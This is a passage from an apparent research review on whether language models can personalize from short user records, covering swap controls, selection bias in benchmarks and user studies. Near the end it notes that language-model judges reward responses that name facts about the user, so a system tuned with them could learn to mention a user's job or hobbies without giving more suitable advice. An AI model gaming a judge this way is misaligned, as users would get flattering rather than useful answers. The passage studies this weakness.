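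Deng and colleagues tested this summary on 30 other people and 20 other products. With the full record, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy was 57.3% for the first wave and 55.8% for the second. With the summary, it rose to 62.3% and 62.6%. Larger models with the full record did not clearly beat the summary.

Another test casts doubt on how personal this improvement was, even though the improvement looks like good evidence that well-chosen personal information helps. Deng and colleagues trained decision trees, which predict using a short series of yes-or-no questions, on the same 20 people's answers. The trees received information about the person and 14 features of each product. The researchers then shuffled the personal information so that each prediction used someone else's. The table shows accuracy on the second wave.

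| Predictor | With the right person's information | With someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, full record | 55.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-nano, learned summary | 62.6% | not reported |
| Decision tree, seven survey answers | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree, scores for the two traits | 68.5% | 65.2% |

The tree with seven answers made the same purchase predictions no matter whose answers it received. It predicted which products people in general would buy, yet was more accurate than the language model with the learned summary. The summary's gain over the full record could therefore come partly from better predictions about the average shopper.

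When the seven answers were combined into scores for the two traits, they did contain information about the individual. The tree was 3.3 points more accurate with the right person's scores than with someone else's (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.0), which is 17% of the distance from the shuffled result to the participants' self-consistency. Deng and colleagues caution that the trees aren't directly comparable with the language model, because the trees were trained on human answers. However, a company that wanted to predict purchases could easily collect a few hundred answers, so the trees are a realistic baseline.

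The same approach gained no accuracy from information about the person on questions about cognitive biases, such as how the wording of a choice affects people. Predicting the average answer to each question was 74.9% accurate, with partial credit, while trees that also used the person's earlier answers were 74.5% to 74.6% accurate.

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) replaced the full record with a profile for 100 people from the same dataset. The profile described each person's background, how they make decisions and what they value. With two small models, it was 1.2 to 1.3 points more accurate than the full record. Most of the gain came from the part about what people value, and the gain depended largely on the product questions. Such a small gain could also come from a tidier description that makes typical answers easier to predict. Swapping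 profiles between participants would help test this.

### Facebook posts and people at the extremes

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked specifically at people far from the average. They had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read a person's Facebook posts and complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person, then compared the resulting trait scores with the person's real ones.

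Two controls accounted for the average. One drew answers at random from the population's distribution of scores. The other had the same language models complete the questionnaire without seeing any posts, which showed their default answers.

Giving the models the posts did not consistently improve their predictions. The models were most accurate for people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed close to the middle, or they were good at one end and poor at the other. A model can produce the second pattern without using the posts, for example by rating everyone as agreeable, which is right for agreeable people and badly wrong for disagreeable ones.

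More text did not reliably reduce the error either. The open models' predictions fluctuated as the amount of text increased, while GPT-4's stayed comparatively stable. This stability could mean that GPT-4 had learned everything useful from the first few posts, or that the posts had little effect on its predictions. The comparison with the default answers makes the second explanation more plausible.

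Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's real Big Five scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 was the best at turning these scores into matching answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. For those traits at least, GPT-4 seems to have had more difficulty inferring personality from posts than answering as someone with a given personality.

Youyou and colleagues' results with Likes show that Facebook activity contains information about personality, but posts may be a less useful source, since many are about birthdays, news or the weather. All four models are also old by current standards, so the study is better evidence that this kind of test is needed than that today's best models would fail it.

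### Swapping one person's record for another's

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on the records of real people in LaMP, replacing items in the prompt with items from other users. They measured the effect with a quality index, which equals 100 for the person's own items, and with the rise in the log-probability of each token of the correct output compared with having no items. A rise of 0.041 means that each token became about 4% more probable.

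| Items in the prompt | Quality index | Rise in log-probability | Share of the rise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 100.0 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Similar items from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 | 59% |
| The person's own, with contexts and actions mixed up | 98.7 | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random items from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 12% |

Liu and colleagues matched the similar items to the originals by content, length and relevance to the question, but not by what the user had done. For example, a review of one novel might replace a review of another, whatever rating its writer gave. Because they matched individual items, the other user didn't need similar tastes overall. They found adequate matches for 87.5% of the items and left out the rest.

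Using other people's similar items lowered the quality index by less than one point, but that loss is more serious than it looks because the index is high even without personal information. On what seems to be a comparable index, the model scored about 96 without any items, which leaves a possible gain of only about four points.

The log-probabilities are easier to interpret because they start from zero when there are no items. Similar items from other users produced 59% of the rise, so at least 41% of it depended on having the right person's items. Random items produced 29%, which would make the personal part 71%, but that figure includes the benefit of relevance because random items were also less relevant to the question.

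Mixing up the contexts and actions in the person's own record, so that a review might appear with the rating from a different review, was more harmful than using other people's similar items. Part of what the model learns from a record is evidently how to do the task.

### What this implies for a few dozen interactions

Studies of short records often report that accuracy rises quickly with the first few examples. This rise alone doesn't show that the model is learning about the person, because it may instead be learning how people use a rating scale, what a good answer looks like or which products are popular. These things are much the same for everyone and take only a few examples to learn, so learning them is likely to make accuracy rise steeply and soon level off.

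Zhang and colleagues report modest gains with three preference pairs. These gains are harder to attribute to average preferences, because their baseline was a fine-tuned population model.

Researchers could add a swap to most studies of short records with little extra work. They already have other participants' records, so they need only rerun the test with each person's record replaced by someone else's. Doing this at every record length would give two learning curves, one for people's own records and one for swapped records. The change in the gap between them as records get longer would show how quickly the model learns about the person, while the lower, swapped curve would show what the model could have learned from anyone's record.

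A short record can still contain a lot about a person. Twenty-four minutes of interview gave Claude much more information than demographics did, and two scores based on seven survey answers improved predictions of what people would buy. But the interview covered people's whole lives, and the system selected the seven answers from hundreds, which are advantages that thirty ordinary questions to a chatbot don't have.

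### Whether averages hide larger gains

Supporters of personalization can reasonably reply that most tests include many questions on which people agree, and that a personal record cannot help much with those. A small average gain could therefore hide a large one on the questions where people disagree.

The share of questions that are divisive limits how large the hidden gain can be. If a tenth of the questions are divisive and the record makes no difference to the rest, the gain on the divisive ones is ten times the average. An average gain of two points would then mean 20 points on the divisive questions, which would be a major success. But the full record added only 0.2 points to demographics in the 19 studies, which would mean a gain of two points on those questions.

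This limit doesn't apply if the record helps with some questions and harms others, because the effects cancel out in the average. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adding history improved average quality but made many individual outputs worse. An average effect near zero could therefore combine large gains and losses, and users would still experience the losses.

WikiPersonas gives some support to the reply, since the wrong person's description did serious harm only on the divergent questions. The evidence from real people supports it less. Di Cursi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from Facebook posts for people at the extremes, who should benefit most from personalization. Liu and colleagues give only overall results for their swaps, so it is unclear whether the person's own items mattered more on divisive questions.

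To test this fairly, researchers have to select divisive questions without looking at the answers they will use for scoring. They should use a separate group of people to find out how evenly each question divides opinion, then test the system on everyone's answers. If they kept only the cases in which a person disagreed with the majority, a population model would be wrong every time and a coin toss would be right half the time, so almost any personalized system would look impressive by comparison. If the reply is correct, a person's own record should predict their answers little better than someone else's record would when most people agree on a question, and its advantage should grow as opinion becomes more evenly split.

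## Whether people with long records can stand in for people with short ones

Most learning curves come from truncated-record tests, in which researchers hide part of a long record. A curve may show accuracy with 30 items, but everyone tested has produced hundreds. Someone who has produced only 30 may be a different kind of person, and swapping records between the people tested would not reveal this, because they all have long records.

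We write A(n | N) for a system's accuracy when it sees n items from a person whose full record has N. A truncated-record test that shows the system 30 items from people who have 300 measures A(30 | 300). A company that wants to know how well its chatbot will suit an occasional user, whose full record has only 30 items, needs A(30 | 30).

### The same thirty items from different people

In an invented example, people have a settled preference about each pair of responses but don't always choose in line with it. Heavy users, with 300 items each, follow their preference 90% of the time. Occasional users, with 30 items each, pay less attention and follow theirs 75% of the time. Inconsistent choices also make a less informative record, so after 30 items the system can work out the settled preference on 80% of new pairs for heavy users and 70% for occasional ones. Its prediction is correct if it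 has the preference right and the person follows it, or if it has the preference wrong and the person goes against it:

A(30 | 300) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

A(30 | 30) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%

The truncated-record test overstates accuracy for occasional users by 14 points. Normalized accuracy, which divides accuracy by how often people repeat their own choices, would hide this problem. If heavy users repeated their choices 82% of the time and occasional users 62.5%, normalized accuracy would be 0.90 for heavy users and 0.96 for occasional users, so the model would appear to serve occasional users better.

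Comparing people who have records of different lengths causes another error. Suppose the system reaches 82% when it sees all 300 items from the heavy users. A researcher who gives the system everyone's full record will find that accuracy rises from 60% at 30 items to 82% at 300. The rise has two parts:

A(300 | 300) − A(30 | 30) = [A(300 | 300) − A(30 | 300)] + [A(30 | 300) − A(30 | 30)]

22 = 8 + 14

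Only 8 of the 22 points come from the longer record. The other 14 come from the difference between heavy and occasional users.

Heavy users may also be easier to predict because the system has learned mostly from people like them. If one user in ten has 300 items and the rest have 30 each, the heavy users supply 53% of all the items. A population model trained on those items will lean towards heavy users' tastes.

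The truncated-record test can also understate accuracy, because heavy users may bring a chatbot ten kinds of task while an occasional user asks only about spreadsheets. If preferences on each topic are separate and κ is 9, 30 items spread over ten topics explain 25% of the variance between people, while 30 items about spreadsheets alone explain 77%, the same figures as for ten traits and one trait in the earlier example.

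Heavy users' items are also closer together in time. A person's latest 30 posts cover a month if they post daily but two and a half years if they post monthly, so a monthly poster's older posts may be out of date.

Some new users will become heavy users, and a test on the first 30 items of long records is the right one for them. If one new user in ten goes on to produce 300 items and the rest stop at 30, average accuracy for people who have just reached 30 items is 0.1 × 74% + 0.9 × 60%, or about 61%.

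### How researchers choose whom to test

LaMP, the set of tests built from real documents and ratings, includes only authors with at least 50 papers and reviewers with at least 100 reviews. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used an even stricter selection. Its method, OPPU, trains a small set of extra parameters for each person, which takes a lot of data, so the paper tested it on the 100 people with the longest histories in each task. It used everyone else's data to train the shared base model, Llama 2 7B.

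| What the system predicts | Average record in LaMP | Average record of OPPU's test users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers an author cites | 91 | 318 |
| Stars in a product review | 188 | 960 |
| Title of a scholarly paper | 90 | 443 |
| A tweet in the user's style | 18 | 121 |
| Tag for a movie | 159 | 56 |
| Headline of a news article | 287 | 270 |

In the first four tasks, the test users' records were three to seven times as long as the LaMP average. The last two tasks don't follow this pattern, probably because the LaMP averages come from the version of the benchmark that trains and tests on different users, while OPPU's test users come from the version that tests people on their later items.

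Choosing so few people also makes the results less reliable. Without retrieval, OPPU reduced the average error in predicting product ratings from 0.223 stars to 0.179. The test had only 112 questions, so the total error fell from 25 stars to 20.

Park and colleagues developed ProTTT, which stores what it learns about a person in a small add-on. When they varied the record length, they included only people with at least 300 items. Using the same people at every length is a good way to isolate the effect of a longer record, but even the results for 10 items come from people with at least 300. Their training data from the forum ChangeMyView also excluded anyone with fewer than eight posts and comments.

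*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a study designed to bring real people back into this research, excluded most of the users it started with. Zhang and colleagues began with 98,334 users of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and told them apart by internet address. They kept people who wrote in English and had at least three conversations and 15 turns, and removed those who showed signs of automated or malicious use. This left 16,573 people, or 17%.

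Filtering can change what the people in a sample are like as well as how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues had a language model list each person's attributes, then measured how much the lists differed between people. The average distance was 0.656 for unfiltered WildChat users and 0.737 for a filtered subset of 5,000. They chose the subset partly for its diversity, so some of the increase is deliberate. But they also observed that many of the unfiltered users only talked about coding or hardly used the chatbot. Such people may be easier to predict than those in the subset, in which case a test on the subset would underestimate accuracy for unfiltered users.

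Famous people are an extreme case of the same selection, since few users leave as much behind as they do.

### Comparing active and less active people

Tan and colleagues also tested OPPU on less active people. For movie tags and tweets, they drew 20 people at random from each range of record lengths. OPPU did better than the other methods in every range, and its lead was larger among people with longer records.

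The lead may have grown because a personal set of parameters needs a long record to learn from. But each range contains different people, so it may also have grown because active people are more consistent or have more distinctive habits. With only 20 people per range, a few unusual people could also have affected the pattern. The Polymarket study also compared different people and found the opposite trend for beliefs, which were harder to predict for wallets that had bet on more markets.

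Researchers could use existing data to separate the effect of a record's length from the effect of whose record it is. They would group people by the length of their full records, show the system 30 items from each person, and compare its accuracy across the groups. If accuracy were similar for people with 40, 100 and 300 items, people with long records could stand in for people with short ones. If it differed, the researchers could weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of a service's real users.

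Researchers can measure average accuracy using people with short records, because a test with enough people needs only one held-out answer from each. With 1,000 people and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Long records are necessary only for plotting how accuracy changes for the same person as their record grows, or for testing methods that require long records.

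A search of 300 items is also more likely than a search of 30 to find one close to the new question, and a truncated-record test can accidentally preserve this advantage.

Tan and colleagues tested what happens without good matches by keeping only the 100 items in each person's record that were least similar to the question. The table shows the results for scholarly titles, scored by the overlap in individual words between the generated title and the original.

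| Method | Full record | 100 least similar items |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieved item in the prompt | 0.505 | 0.475 |
| OPPU without retrieval | 0.519 | 0.493 |

Without any personal information, the score was 0.476. Retrieval therefore lost all of its advantage when the similar items were removed, while OPPU kept about 40% of its advantage. People with short records probably face a milder version of this problem, since Tan and colleagues deliberately removed the best matches. Each person also still had up to 100 items, so the experiment doesn't show whether OPPU would have an advantage with 30.

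### How much people disagree

The value of a short record also depends on how much people disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, using Llama 2 7B for the reward models. In P-SOUPS, six simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In PersonalLLM, the benchmark by Zollo and colleagues, eight reward models serve as the users. Only the third dataset, in which people compare summaries of Reddit posts, has real users, and the study used the five who had labeled the most.

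The table shows how many percentage points a personalized reward model gained over a common one trained on the same data. The personalized model learns a list of numbers for each user alongside the preferences that users share. The largest training sets had 50,000 samples for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 35,000 for the Reddit summaries.

| Dataset | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Gain with 1,000 samples | Gain with the largest training set |
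|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 100% | +5 | +37 |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 87% | +6 | +14 |
| Reddit summaries (real) | 49% | −2 | +4 |

With real people, who agreed on half the pairs, personalization made predictions slightly worse when data were scarce and only slightly better when data were plentiful. The personalized model scored 57% with 1,000 samples, while a reward model that had not been trained on these annotators' choices scored 65%. A thousand samples is a lot, because even if that was the total for all five annotators, it would be 200 per person.

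Dong and colleagues also found that each annotator agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, though these figures are somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The best personalized model was right only 68% of the time, so for these five people, a better model of the majority's preferences could have helped more than a better model of their differences.

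Occasional users may not agree with one another as much as these annotators did. People who label thousands of summaries may come to apply the same standards, while someone who labels 30 may follow their own tastes. If so, personalization would help occasional users more than the test suggests, but their choices would also be noisier.

People with unusual tastes are the hardest to serve from a short record. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The common model predicted 35% of this user's choices, the personalized model 57%, and a separate model trained only on the user's own data 71%. A separate model isn't affected by other people's tastes, which is an advantage for someone who doesn't share them, but it needs far more data than an occasional user provides.

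Dong and colleagues tested new users with short records, though only simulated ones from PersonalLLM. The most successful method was group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small module on many users to predict a new person's preferences from a few examples. With 30 preference pairs, GPO was right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the common model. Its accuracy rose to 85% with 100 pairs and did not improve further with 300.

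Simulated users don't have full records of different lengths, so this doesn't directly measure A(30 | 30). A simulated user who supplies 30 pairs is the same kind of user as one who supplies 300, so A(30 | 30) and A(30 | 300) are equal by design. GPO also did worse than the common model for the five real annotators at every amount of data, even though those annotators were in its training data.

### People who returned after two years

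The participants in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, are closer to the people a cold start affects. They had about six conversations each. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited them back two years later, and 530 from 52 countries took part. In 2023, only 5.3% of these people used language models every day, and 19.4% had never used one.

Each participant talked to four models about a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing, without knowing which model was which. One was a generic Llama 3.1 8B. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of it on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another copy on the same ratings, adding a short set of learned numbers for each person. The fourth model had a description of the person in its prompt, based either on demographics alone or on a GPT-4o summary of the person's survey answers and conversations.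 For half of the participants, it was the larger Llama 70B.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, with numbers for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

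Most of the improvement over the generic model came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general. Adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points, a quarter of the total improvement. When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

Response length explains some of these results. The fine-tuned models wrote longer responses, which people tended to prefer, and the model with a description in its prompt wrote the shortest. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with the description was no longer significantly less likely than the generic model to rank first. The individually adapted model kept its advantage over the generic model, so length alone doesn't explain its success.

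The experiment is the best available evidence on real people with short records, but it tests only one way of learning from those records, uses a small model, and doesn't vary the record length. The records were also two years old, though that may not have mattered much, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still described them. A milder selection bias also remains, because people who return for a second study are probably more interested in chatbots than those who don't.

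Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When GPT-4o read a participant's four real conversations, it picked that person's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. Across all participants, GPT-4o's rankings were close to the real ones, but they put the model fine-tuned on everyone's ratings ahead of the individually adapted one. When GPT-4o held its own conversations in the participant's role, its overall ranking of the four models matched the participants' ranking, but it picked the individual's favorite only 32% of the time.

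### Whether people notice personalization

Participants in PRISM-X also chose which of the first responses felt most personalized. The models ranked in the same order as before, so the one with a description of the person in its prompt seemed the least personalized. In 79% of trials, the response that felt most personalized was also the favorite. People may find it hard to distinguish a response written for them from one that is simply good.

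To study where personalization goes wrong with real conversations, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract lasting facts and preferences from chats, then paid annotators to judge whether each one was justified. Compared with simulated conversations, an additional 22% of the attributes from real ones were problematic. More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. Such mistakes are probably harder to avoid with a short record, because there may be no later conversation to correct them.

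Models also selected too many of the attributes they had extracted. For a new request, each annotator considered about 20% of them relevant, while five language models selected 40–60%.

In the final test, the same five models received only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant and wrote personalized responses. Annotators rated 54.6% of these as worse than or equal to a generic response. On average, responses by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were rated slightly above neutral, while those by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B were rated worse than generic ones.

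Language-model judges gave the personalized responses higher scores than human annotators did, and even the best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.37. Several judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, but these mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. A system developed with such judges could learn to mention a user's job or hobbies without giving more suitable advice.

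The main weakness of this evidence is that three annotators rated responses meant for strangers. They could tell when a reference to someone's interests was clumsy, but not whether that person would have welcomed it. However, the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged responses to their own queries, and they didn't prefer the ones that used their memories either.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, also asked the users themselves. They had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a survey of about 26 minutes on personality, life events, hobbies and other subjects. A control group's chatbot received neither.

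The table gives the differences from the control group as Cohen's d, which expresses them in standard deviations. Values around 0.2 are usually considered small and values around 0.8 large.

| Measure | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| How personalized the chatbot seemed (after five days) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Competence (after the first day) | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Appropriateness of its responses (after the first day) | −0.07 | −0.08 |
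| Uptake of its advice (after the first day) | −0.35 | −0.41 |

People clearly noticed the personalization but didn't consider the chatbot more competent or its responses more appropriate. At first, they were less inclined to take its advice. The memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day, only instructions to personalize, so the instructions may have caused this reluctance. Over the five days, people in every group became more likely to take the advice, and this increase was fastest in the group with survey profiles.

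The memory group's records grew naturally from nothing to four conversations, so its results resemble a learning curve for new users. Ratings of usefulness rose by 0.14 points a day in the control group and by an estimated 0.04 points a day more in the memory group, with a standard error of 0.03. This difference is not statistically significant, but the true difference could be as large as 0.1 points a day.

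Akbulut and colleagues also excluded 82 people with thin records, who had skipped unusually many survey questions or given nearly uniform answers, because they wanted profiles detailed enough for personalization. If personalization brought little benefit to people with detailed profiles, it probably wouldn't have done more for those 82.

The control group's chatbot may have done well because people explained their problems to it. Someone who spends 15 minutes describing an argument with a friend supplies much of the needed information, and a summary of yesterday's conversation may add little. A record could be more useful when someone types a single line and relies on the chatbot to fill in the rest.
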